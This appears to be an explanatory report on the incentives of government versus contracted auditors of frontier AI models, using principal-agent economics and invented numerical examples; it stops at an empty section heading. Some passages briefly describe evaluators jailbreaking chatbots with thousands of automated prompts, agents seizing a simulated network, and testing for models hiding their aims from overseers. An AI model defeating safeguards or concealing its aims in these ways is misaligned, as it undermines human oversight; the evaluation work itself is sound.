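# Government and Contracted Auditors of Frontier AI Models: How Their Incentives Compare

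## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and what is being compared

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current state of the art, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Developers and a small number of outside bodies test these models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Some of the outside bodies are government institutes staffed by salaried examiners, whose pay does not depend on how many examinations they carry out or on what they find. Others are private organisations, for-profit and non-profit, that examine a company under a contract or agreement with it. An auditor is any outside body, government or private, that examines a developer's models or safety practices and reports a judgement. Auditors that mainly test models are usually called evaluators, and the company under examination is called the auditee.

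Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for a market of private auditors, partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. Several of their many co-authors work at private bodies that would compete in that market. Rishi Sunak, who created the British government's institute when he was prime minister, argues instead that checking on the companies is a job for democratic institutions (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express). Both sides oppose letting developers grade their own work. They disagree partly about which arrangement gives testers better incentives to test thoroughly and keep improving their tests.

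### The main bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI on behalf of governments and tests leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can evaluate models itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

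Among the private evaluators, METR, a California non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, mainly looks for deceptive behaviour, such as a model hiding its aims from the people overseeing it. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

### How an evaluation works

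Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. The developer lets them test the model, often before its public release, and decides what else they can examine. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Evaluators can then measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to have access to the model's internal workings, training processes and staff interviews as well. They note that developers currently grant non-public access mostly through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

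The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with clearer instructions, more time, or a better scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again. Elicitation can also mean attacking the safeguards. The Indian Express describes AISI staff using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced instructions it had at first refused to give. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and would presumably have reported that the safeguards held if it had stopped after three.

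The result of a capability evaluation depends partly on the evaluator's effort. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave models the goal of taking control of part of a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures. AISI cautioned that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the results further. A capability evaluation therefore gives something like a lower bound on what a model can do under the test conditions, and how far that bound falls below the model's actual ability depends on how hard the evaluator tried.

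The evaluator then has to judge what the outcome means. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way. Reading every step takes far longer than checking the booking, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators must also judge their own tests. In the network exercise, a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the fault, but readers could not have discovered it from the headline result alone.

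The last step is the report, which may go to the developer, to a government, to the public, or to each in a different version. NIST stated that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat much of this work, even in principle. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. They sort audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor takes on trust, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible.

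### Hidden effort

Economists analyse situations like this in terms of a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf and has interests of their own. If the principal could watch the agent work, or infer the agent's effort from the result, a simple contract would be enough. When neither is possible, the principal faces a problem that economists call hidden action or moral hazard. In the evaluation of frontier models, the public is the ultimate principal and the examiner is the agent. Ministers, agency heads or the managers of a private firm stand between them, and sometimes so does the developer, who may be both the subject of the examination and the examiner's client.

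A house survey has the same structure. A couple buying a house hire a surveyor, who can spend a day in the loft and under the floorboards or an hour walking through the rooms. The report may look much the same either way. If damp appears three years later, the couple will struggle to prove that the surveyor could have found it. They cannot see the surveyor's thoroughness, meaning the effort and care put into one examination with the methods at hand.

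The surveyor could also buy a thermal camera and learn to use it. This is an example of improvement, which means investing in better methods, tools and staff for later examinations. The money is spent now and most of the benefit goes to future clients, so the present couple have little reason to pay for it. An incentive to be thorough does not necessarily encourage improvement. A heavy penalty for each missed defect might make the surveyor slow and careful without leading him to replace his old damp meter. A salaried surveyor with time for research might develop excellent instruments but be lazy about using them on any particular house.

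An example with invented numbers shows how well a clean report can hide low effort. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw, that a thorough evaluator finds such a flaw 90% of the time and a careless one 30%, and that neither raises false alarms.

- The thorough evaluator reports no serious flaw in 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% of examinations.
- The careless evaluator reports no serious flaw in 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 97% of examinations.

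Someone who saw only the verdicts would need roughly a hundred of them to tell the two evaluators apart with reasonable confidence. Yet the chance that a model is flawed despite a clean report is about 1% (0.01/0.91) with the thorough evaluator and about 7% (0.07/0.97) with the careless one. Real evaluations mostly produce graded measurements, which give the reader more information than a verdict. But a low measurement is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect a weak model or a weak attempt to elicit its capabilities.

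Improving evaluations probably matters more for AI models than for houses, because models change so fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Tests also become outdated. According to Help Net Security, AISI found that the models in its network exercise formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulated networks. An evaluator still using the older networks might have missed this behaviour, however carefully they ran each test.

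### Four separate questions

Disputes over evaluation are often about whether the evaluators should be government or private. That choice determines only who employs the evaluator, not who pays for the evaluation, who chooses the evaluator, or who checks the evaluator's work.

The employer matters because it can promote, dismiss or redirect staff, and its priorities can change. Employers differ even within government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out a reorganisation that moved AISI to the Cabinet Office from another department. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could alter or mute findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

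Who pays for an evaluation can vary even when the evaluators' employer stays the same. Gray Swan (2026), a private security company, carries out private evaluations for AI developers and also publishes evaluations that, according to its press release, it funds and fully controls itself. Because developers are among its customers, it may have reason to keep them content even in work they do not pay for. Companies can also help fund the public employees who review them. The US Food and Drug Administration employs salaried reviewers but collects part of its budget in fees from the drug companies whose products they review.

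AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, which also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. Because developers can withhold their models, an institute that takes no money from them may still have a motive to stay on good terms with them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. They coded twelve African evaluation projects from documents and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and an independent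 evaluation is not necessarily thorough, but the finding suggests that a comparison of evaluators' incentives should consider who controls these other resources as well as who pays.

The simplest way to check an auditor is a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit to see whether the first result was true. In a household survey, for example, a second surveyor might revisit one house in twenty. Brundage and colleagues propose a more permanent check, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Either check could apply to a government institute or a private firm.

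The four arrangements that come up most often answer the questions as follows.

| Arrangement | Who employs the examiner? | Who pays? | Who chooses the examiner? | Who checks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried examiner | Government | Usually taxpayers | Government, though the developer may control access | Superiors and the legislature |
| Government-paid contractor | Private body | Public body | Usually the public body | The public body, if it orders back-checks |
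| Auditee-pays contractor | Private body | Developer | Developer | Often nobody outside the contract |
| Donor-funded non-profit | Private non-profit | Foundations and individuals | The non-profit selects its subjects, and the developer may control access | Donors, and other researchers where it publishes |

The last column gives what is typical, and a law or contract could change any entry. AISI and CAISI employ salaried examiners. The EU AI Office can appoint outside experts as government-paid contractors. Irregular's work for developers is close to the auditee-pays arrangement, and METR is close to the donor-funded one. Mixtures are also common. For example, AISI built its simulated network with help from SpecterOps, a private American security company.

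Keeping the questions separate changes what a piece of evidence can show. If auditors go easy on the companies that choose and pay them, that is evidence against this arrangement, but not against using a private firm that a ministry selects and pays, and whose work it rechecks. Likewise, if officials on fixed salaries put in little effort where nobody reviews their work, the remedy might be to review it rather than hire a private contractor.

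### What evidence would settle the comparison

The ideal study would give salaried examiners and contracted auditors the same models, with equal access, time and computing budgets, and later establish what each group had missed. Random assignment would help, since an institute and a firm may attract different people and receive different models. Researchers would compare thoroughness by counting the real flaws each group found, and improvement by tracking over several years whose tests kept up with the models.

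No such study appears to exist, and ordinary practice will not easily produce one, because evaluators receive different versions of a model at different times and on different terms. It is also hard to establish afterwards which flaws a model had. Brundage and colleagues report that when AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release, developers addressed them. The flaws that evaluators catch therefore tend to disappear, while those they miss may stay hidden for years or show up only in a serious incident. Researchers could partly solve this by planting known flaws in models and giving the models to both kinds of evaluator without saying what the flaws are. However, evaluators who know they are in a trial may search differently than they do in their ordinary work.

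For now, comparisons of government and contracted auditors have to rely on economic theory and on evidence from other industries, where investigators have sometimes checked an inspection's accuracy by repeating it or by waiting for a failure. Those industries are a better guide to how thoroughly auditors will work than to how well they will improve their methods, because evaluators of frontier models can't apply much the same standard for years, as factory inspectors often can.

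## Theory of the salaried official

A salaried examiner earns the same whether they search for an hour or a week. Economists call such pay low-powered because it varies little or not at all with measured results. A commission or a fee per job is high-powered. Economic theory gives two reasons to doubt that people on a flat salary will do as little as they can get away with. Rewarding results can make the work worse if only some of the results are measurable, and officials may work hard for other reasons, such as their reputation or their belief in the job. How far this applies to AI evaluators depends on assumptions that fit some of their work much better than the rest.

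### When a flat salary is the best contract

In the simplest theory of incentive pay, a worker has one task. The employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured output. The worker chooses an effort t, which is worth B(t) to the employer, and C(t) represents the worker's resulting fatigue and lost leisure. Measured output equals effort plus a random error with variance σ², and r is how much the worker dislikes risk.

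The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so that α = C′(t). The employer anticipates this and chooses the α that maximises the joint gain, B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ², where the last term is the burden of an uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the solution:

α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²)

Here B′ is the value of one more unit of effort, and C″ measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. If one more evaluation is worth $10,000 and rC″σ² equals 1, the best bonus is $5,000 per evaluation. If the variance of the measurement error tripled, the best bonus would fall to $2,500. In this theory, measurement error reduces the bonus but never eliminates it, so it was puzzling that so many employment contracts contain no bonus.

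Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is that most jobs contain several tasks, and that some of these are much easier to measure than others. Their leading example is teaching, where test scores capture basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. For an AI evaluator, the measurable task might be completing evaluations and the unmeasurable one searching deeply in each of them. With two such tasks, the top of the formula changes from B′ to

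B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value of the measurable task, B₂ is the value of the unmeasurable one, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the person gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose that each extra evaluation is worth $10,000 but takes away 0.8 days of deep search, and that a day of deep search is worth $15,000. A bonus would then buy $10,000 of one thing at the cost of $12,000 of the other, and the employer should not offer it. The result reverses if the tasks help each other. If running many evaluations taught examiners where to look, C₁₂ would be negative and the case for a bonus would be stronger than before.

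A fuller example reuses the earlier invented figures, in which one model in ten is flawed and a thorough evaluation detects 90% of flawed models, while a careless one detects 30%. A thorough evaluation takes 40 hours and a careless one 15. The examiner is content to work 120 hours a month for a flat salary.

| Per month | Flat salary, with instructions to be thorough | Same salary plus $500 per evaluation |
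|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | 3 | 8 |
| Bonus earned | $0 | $4,000 |
| Serious flaws found, on average | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Flawed models given a clean report, on average | 0.03 | 0.56 |

An examiner who stayed thorough under the bonus would earn only $1,500 from it. The table slightly understates the case for the bonus, since extra pay would probably lead examiners to work more hours. With 30 more hours, the careless examiner would complete ten evaluations and find 0.30 flaws a month, more than the thorough one, but would also clear 0.70 flawed models. Which result is better depends on how much people rely on a clean report. If nobody does, ten quick evaluations may be better than three careful ones.

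Paying for flaws found instead of evaluations completed does not help much. At $5,000 per flaw, the thorough examiner would expect a bonus of $1,350 a month and the careless one $1,200 for the same 120 hours of work. That $150 difference is much less than the roughly $2,500 by which luck alone would typically move the thorough examiner's bonus from one month to the next. Paying per flaw would also give examiners a reason to exaggerate.

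Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a builder who remodels a house. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. They assume that the builder can shift attention freely between the two, that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and that the builder is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any reward for punctuality then leads the builder to neglect detail entirely, so the best contract is a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. In practice, people do not abandon careful work for a one-dollar bonus. If attention shifts less freely than the model assumes, the best bonus may be small rather than zero.

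The assumption that people will do some work without incentive pay matters most for a government institute, because a flat salary gets only the effort that staff would make anyway. The theory does not explain how much effort that is. Within that limit, staff have no financial reason to prefer one task to another, so they are willing to follow their employer's instructions. But this indifference also makes them easy to sway. A developer that replies faster after a gentle report could influence an examiner who has nothing to gain from a harsh one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests restricting outside activities more tightly the harder it is to measure and reward the main job. They regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this problem. A ban on staff consulting for developers would be one such rule.

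Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. An institute could reward one team for running a standard set of tests quickly and reliably, and pay another a flat salary for open-ended search. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that speed and care often can't be, because a worker can always trade one for the other within a single job.

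Their analysis of employees and contractors also applies to improving tools and methods, which are assets whose value is hard to measure. An employee's tools belong to the employer, and a flat wage leaves the employee willing to spend time on them when asked. An independent contractor owns the tools and so has a reason to build them. But the contractor then needs a stronger reward for current output, or will give the tools too much attention. (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny later built a theory of contracting out around this kind of ownership.) Employment becomes the better arrangement as measurement gets noisier or workers become more averse to risk. This implies that a salaried institute can be good at improving its tools and methods, but only if its managers ask for that work and protect the time for it.

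### Working for a reputation

Some officials on flat pay work hard to impress future employers or superiors, in the hope of a better job. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) suggests that these career concerns are perhaps the main motive of civil servants. It presents a simplified version of a model by Holmstrom, in which an official's performance equals ability plus effort. Nobody knows the official's ability, including the official, and only the official can see the effort. Today's wage is fixed, but tomorrow's wage will equal the ability that employers infer from today's performance.

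Suppose employers expect an effort of 5 and observe a performance of 12, so they infer an ability of 7. If the official had made an effort of only 3, they would have observed 10 and inferred 5. Each unit of reduced effort therefore lowers apparent ability by one unit, and the official works up to the point where the unpleasantness of one more unit of effort would outweigh the future pay it brings. In equilibrium, employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't make the official look more able than they are, but an official who stopped making it would look less able. Effort reaches the socially best level only if the official cares as much about the future as about the present.

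Tirole lists four conditions for career concerns to be effective. The people who decide on jobs and promotions must be able to see the official's performance, and that performance must help predict how the official would do in later tasks. The official must also care enough about the future, and sending the signal must not be too burdensome.

Laboratories and universities that might hire an AI evaluator can see a published tool or a striking new attack, but almost nobody sees the two extra weeks spent searching an unreleased model when the result is a clean report. Career concerns should therefore encourage evaluators to improve their methods, at least in publishable ways, more than to test thoroughly. An institute could end up with excellent tools and careless testing. Managers can correct some of this by reading the transcripts of confidential work and promoting people for what they see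 there.

In a variation, Tirole assumes that performance equals ability multiplied by effort, so talent shows only when the official tries. Two outcomes are then possible. If employers watch a task, good results build the official's reputation, so the official works at it. If employers ignore the task, the official gains nothing from effort and makes none. The results then contain no information about ability, so employers have no reason to start watching. Routine work, such as retesting a model after a minor update, could easily get stuck in the second outcome even if everyone agreed that it was important.

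### Narrow and broad remits

A remit is the set of tasks and powers a government gives a public body. An AI institute might have a narrow remit to find dangerous capabilities, or a broad one that also includes promoting the industry. CAISI's new name mentions innovation as well as standards, which may indicate a broad remit, but a name is weak evidence.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) uses a career-concerns model with several tasks to study government agencies. It finds that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, and more so if the missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. Specialised officials have stronger incentives. Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy.

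Tirole explains the mechanism using students who can study mathematics, Latin or both. The subjects are equally difficult and equally valuable to society. If universities select on mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Universities then learn little from their Latin grades, so they are right to look at mathematics. Selecting on Latin would be just as stable. In some versions of the theory, officials can divide their effort between tasks in equilibrium, but in one of Tirole's examples this equilibrium disappears if officials have even a slight private preference for one task. A fuzzy mission is like a school where half the students study each subject and nobody knows who studies which. Universities give only partial credit for a good grade and partial blame for a bad one, so all the students have less reason to work.

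When an institute's remit is narrow, an examiner gets full credit for finding a dangerous capability that others missed and full blame for missing one that is later discovered. A superior might excuse a shallow search if the remit is broad, because the institute was also busy negotiating an agreement with the developer.

Safety testing and industry promotion differ in two important ways, unlike the subjects Tirole's students face, which are alike in every respect. Promotion produces visible results quickly, such as signed agreements and satisfied companies, whereas a missed danger may stay hidden for years. Findings of danger can also directly damage promotion, while studying Latin does not damage a student's mathematics. Both differences make officials with a broad remit more likely to drift towards promotion. The drift would probably also affect work on improving tests, since a better test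 for dangerous capabilities is more likely to produce findings that embarrass the industry.

Narrow remits also have drawbacks. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that an agency with a strong mission gives everything else perfunctory attention, if any. Wilson's examples include diplomats who neglect embassy security and power engineers who think too little about conservation. An institute that exists only to find dangers may disregard the benefits lost by delaying a useful model, or overstate a weak finding because findings justify its budget. Tirole's general answer is to let different parts of government argue for different interests and have someone above them balance those interests. On this view, a body that looks for dangers and another that promotes the industry would together produce better information than a single body told to do both.

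The best argument for a broad remit may be that it helps AISI get access to models. These theories assume that officials can observe what they need to, but AISI depends on developers for early access, and developers may be more willing to cooperate with a body that also helps them. An institute with weaker incentives and full access could find more than a zealous one with limited access. This argument would be much weaker if the law guaranteed access.

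### Staff who believe in the mission

Many people who could earn more elsewhere choose public work because they care about what it achieves. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) builds this into a theory of pay. A project succeeds with probability equal to the worker's effort e, which the employer cannot observe. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and gives the worker personal satisfaction θ, plus any bonus b the employer pays for it. The worker chooses e = b + θ, so satisfaction and bonus are perfect substitutes. If the worker has no attractive alternative, the employer does best by paying b = (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if the worker values success at least as much as the employer does.

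Suppose that π is 0.4. For a worker who does not care about the mission (θ = 0), the best bonus is 0.2 and the project succeeds 20% of the time. For a worker with θ = 0.2, the best bonus is 0.1 and the success rate is 30%. For one with θ = 0.4, the best bonus is zero and the success rate is 40%. If the employer paid everyone a flat salary instead, the first worker would do nothing and the success rate would fall to 0%. The second worker's rate would fall to 20%, and the third's would stay at 40%. Flat pay therefore works much better for a well-matched staff than for a random one.

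Besley and Ghatak stress that θ depends on how well the worker's idea of the mission matches the employer's. A researcher who joined an institute to look for catastrophic risks may care much less about measuring how well models help small businesses. An election can change a public body's mission, and Besley and Ghatak expect productivity to fall when it does, at least until people who prefer the new mission have replaced those who preferred the old one. A broad remit may reduce this fall, because any government can find something in it to emphasise, but it also makes it harder to recruit people who care about all of it.

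If private pay rises high enough, even committed staff start to leave, and the public employer has to match more of what they could earn elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak predict that strong private demand for the same workers pushes public bodies towards bonuses, which may reintroduce the distortion that flat pay was supposed to avoid.

They also explain why mission-driven organisations sometimes resist innovation. An employer gains from a change only if it raises π + θ, so it may not gain from a new method that raises output but makes the work less satisfying. For example, automated tools that take over the probing of models could make the job less satisfying for examiners who enjoy probing by hand. However, staff who mainly want to catch dangerous models should welcome anything that catches more of them, so the theory does not imply that salaried examiners will generally be slow to adopt better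 methods.

### Whose side examiners take

Officials can care about their work without caring about the people it affects. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argues that officials should be biased, and that in a range of jobs those who are hostile to their clients do better. In the 2004 draft of the article, his theory concerns an official who decides whether a client deserves something. Effort makes the decision more accurate, and the official puts some positive or negative weight on the client's welfare. An official who wishes the client well works harder if accuracy helps the client, while a hostile official works harder if it harms them.

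Sympathetic officials are more diligent when the client wants an accurate decision, as a patient being considered for heart surgery does, while suspicious officials are more diligent when the client wants an inaccurate one, as a tax cheat does. Complaints strengthen the case for suspicious officials. If clients can get wrong refusals overturned but nobody complains about wrong approvals, errors tend to favour the client.

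The client of an AI evaluator is the developer. Suppose that a developer gains 1 from having a model cleared, whether or not the model is safe, and that wrong refusals go uncorrected 20% of the time and wrong clearances 80% of the time. A more accurate examiner then changes the developer's position in proportion to 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.6. The developer is better off with a careless examiner, so an examiner who likes the company has a reason to be careless. But if the developer would rather find a flaw before release, as it might if the flaw would drive away customers, a friendlier examiner would be more diligent. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed problems found before release, which suggests that developers' interests sometimes coincide with the public's, though this is least likely for dangers that fall mainly on the public.

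Prendergast's case for hostile officials, in the 2004 draft, assumes that the employer can see whatever information the official obtains, so the official can be lazy but not dishonest. But examiners of AI models have to interpret ambiguous results, and one who is hostile to a developer might search hard and then overstate what they found. A hostile examiner is therefore more useful if someone else can read the transcripts.

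Employers cannot simply choose officials with the bias they want, because people choose which jobs to apply for. The draft shows that public jobs may attract the people who most share the employer's aims and those who most oppose them, while people in the middle stay away. An evaluation institute might attract both people who are alarmed by AI and people who think the alarm is exaggerated and want to protect developers from it. This result depends on applicants caring about what happens even if someone else gets the job, and it matters only where officials have real discretion. According to the draft, higher pay can also attract people who are mainly interested in the money, which could lower average effort, although average effort could also rise. An institute that raises salaries to compete with AI companies may also need to select applicants more carefully.

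### Avoiding complaints

An official who wants a quiet life or a clean record may prefer decisions that nobody will protest. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits Of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, points out that complaints are a primary means of overseeing bureaucracies, and that officials may therefore give in to people they should refuse. Clare Leaver (2009) calls this kind of conduct "minimal squawk".

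In AI evaluation, false alarms are likely to attract far more protest than missed dangers. A developer has the staff, data and motive to expose a false alarm, while the people a missed danger might harm usually do not know that an evaluation took place. Suppose that developers expose every false alarm, but only one missed danger in ten comes to light. An examiner who believes with probability p that a flaw is real then faces a 1 − p chance of being publicly wrong if they report it, and a 0.1p chance if they keep quiet. An examiner who cared only about avoiding public error would report the flaw only if p exceeded 1/1.1, or about 91%. If half of all missed dangers came to light, the threshold would fall to about 67%.

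This gives examiners a reason to be lenient even though no developer pays them. It also discourages them from looking into areas where they expect an argument. They have less reason to improve their tests, too, because a developer can dispute a new test more easily than an established one, and an official who misses a danger can say that the standard tests did not reveal it. Pressure to be stricter would come from people who complain about missed dangers, such as legislators, journalists or a rival institute. A narrow remit should strengthen that pressure, since outsiders would know whom to blame.

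### Leniency, effort and discretion

A flat salary removes one reward for leniency, because the examiner loses no fee by reporting bad news, but other rewards remain. Tirole thinks that capture, in which an interest group gets officials to use their information in its favour, is a greater concern in government than in private corporations because officials are difficult to give formal incentives. A company can offer an official goodwill or a later job, and a flat salary gives the official no reason to refuse. The prospect of such a job need not make an examiner lenient, because developers also hire people who have shown that they can break models. How officials respond to that prospect is an empirical question.

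The standard protection against capture is to limit examiners' discretion. If a rule book specifies which tests to run and for how long, an examiner has fewer chances to do a developer a favour, and superiors can easily check that the work was done. This guarantees a minimum of thoroughness. But deep search depends on following up surprises, and a rule book that takes two years to revise would seriously hinder improvement when models change every few months.

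Supervision offers a way to keep the discretion. Tirole notes that monitoring is often more pervasive in government than in firms because formal rewards are weaker, and he cites Wilson's finding that the director of the FBI met congressional committees more than eighteen times a year. Such meetings reveal little about how hard anyone searched a particular model. Back-checks and planted flaws would reveal much more. They would also weaken the theoretical case for completely flat pay, which depends on nobody being able to measure depth of search. If an institute repeated one evaluation in ten and compared the results, it could promote people for thoroughness, and might pay a modest bonus for it, without shifting their effort towards completing more evaluations.

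## Theory of the contracted auditor

A contractor who finds a cheaper way to run an evaluation keeps the saving, and one who builds a better test can ask the customer to pay more for it. A salaried examiner can usually do neither. Contractors are therefore likely to put more effort into cutting costs, and often into developing new methods too. Whether the public benefits depends on how much the cheaper methods reduce quality and whether the customer wants better tests.

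### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should contract it out. Their main example is prisons. If the government could write down everything it wanted, they argue, it would get the same result either way, because it could put the same terms into a contract with an employee or a firm. The choice matters when some of the quality is non-contractible, meaning that no enforceable contract can specify it. Whoever owns the assets then has the right to decide what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. For prisons, the asset is the building, while for an AI evaluator it would mostly be test suites, software and simulated environments for testing models.

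The model has one manager, who either owns the facility as a contractor or works in it as a public employee. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into quality innovation, which is worth β(i) after deducting what it costs to introduce. An evaluator might cut costs by reading a sample of the transcripts instead of all of them, and might innovate by finding a new way to elicit hidden capabilities. Cost-cutting of this kind reduces thoroughness, while quality innovation is a form of improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the total gain to society is

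−b(e) + c(e) − e + β(i) − i

This is largest when c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1, where the prime denotes the effect of one more unit of effort. These conditions define the first best, the outcome if the government could contract on everything.

A contractor can cut costs without permission as long as the result still meets the letter of the contract. It keeps the whole saving and bears none of the loss in quality, so it keeps cutting until c′ = 1. A quality innovation earns it nothing unless the government agrees to pay extra. Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor innovates only until β′/2 = 1.

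A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the employee and still carry out part of their idea. Let λ be the share of the gain that the government would lose without that employee. The two sides bargain over this share and split it equally, which gives (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1. The employee takes the damage to quality into account because the government will pay only for the net gain. But the employee receives at most half of any gain, so they make too little effort of either kind.

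Suppose c = 4√e, b = 0.5e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The contractor's conditions become 2/√e = 1 and 1/√i = 1, so e = 4 and i = 1. The employee's conditions become 0.25 × (2/√e − 0.5) = 1 and 0.5/√i = 1, so e is about 0.2 and i = 0.25.

| | Cost-cutting (e) | Innovation (i) | Change in quality, β − b | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 1.8 | 4 | +7.1 | 6.7 |
| Contractor | 4 | 1 | +2.0 | 5.0 |
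| Public employee | 0.2 | 0.25 | +1.9 | 3.2 |

The contractor puts four times as much effort into innovation as the employee, but its cost-cutting cancels half of the quality that innovation adds. Quality is almost the same under both arrangements, and nearly all of the contractor's advantage comes from lower costs.

The ranking depends on how harmful cost-cutting is and how hard the employee is to replace. The next table gives the total surplus when cost-cutting does more damage (b = 0.9e), when the employee is harder to replace (λ = 0.8), and when both are true.

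| | Contractor | Employee, λ = 0.5 | Employee, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5e | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| b = 0.9e | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

With these numbers, the employee comes out ahead only with both changes. The contractor makes the same choices in both rows because it ignores b, but in the second row its cost-cutting offsets 90% of the value of its innovation.

Hart and colleagues prove more generally that costs are always lower with a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower. A contractor is clearly better if cost-cutting does little harm, or if there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is clearly better if the harm from cost-cutting almost cancels the savings and either innovation is unimportant or the employees are hard to replace.

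In AI evaluation, cutting corners probably does a lot of harm but innovation is also very important, so it doesn't fit any of these cases neatly, and much depends on λ. λ is low if an examiner's new method consists of well-documented code, which the institute can keep using after the examiner leaves, but it may be close to 1 if the method depends on a rare talent for breaking safeguards. In the first example (b = 0.5e), an employee with λ = 1 would innovate as much as the contractor and yield a surplus of 5.2, slightly more than the contractor's 5.0.

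Such an employee must also be able to obtain a reward for being indispensable. A government pay scale may prevent this, in which case λ is effectively zero and the model predicts no innovation. That is too pessimistic, because the model leaves out the career concerns and sense of mission that can motivate officials on a flat salary. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* makes the related criticism that Hart and colleagues simply assume public managers are easier to replace than private ones. It proposes instead that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control over the assets, which makes it rational for governments to be softer about their budgets.

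Hart and colleagues also rule out cost-cutting that does more damage than it saves, although they note that a contractor who fails to train prison guards might do that. An AI evaluator who saves a week of work but misses a dangerous capability might too. If b were 1.5e in the example, with λ back at 0.5, the contractor's surplus would be 1.0 and the employee's 2.9.

They also assume that the government can see the quality of the service, even though it could not prove it in court. In AI evaluation it often can't. A ministry that can't tell a better test from one that is merely different has no reason to pay more for it, so the contractor loses much of its reason to innovate. The employee's need for approval doesn't prevent careless work either, because an examiner can skim transcripts without asking permission. Their model is therefore a better guide to the choice of methods, which a superior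 can usually observe, than to how diligently people apply them.

Competition could improve the contractor's performance. Hart and colleagues show that private supply would be socially optimal if customers could judge quality for themselves and suppliers competed at every level of quality. But the public can't judge the quality of an evaluation for itself. A government could replace an evaluator that did a bad job, but only if it noticed the problem.

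Politics can also distort the choice, towards either contracting or in-house provision. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician can extract a larger bribe by awarding a contract than by appointing a manager, because the manager has no job security and so would pay little for the post. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs will lean towards keeping the service in-house.

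### When the developer is the buyer

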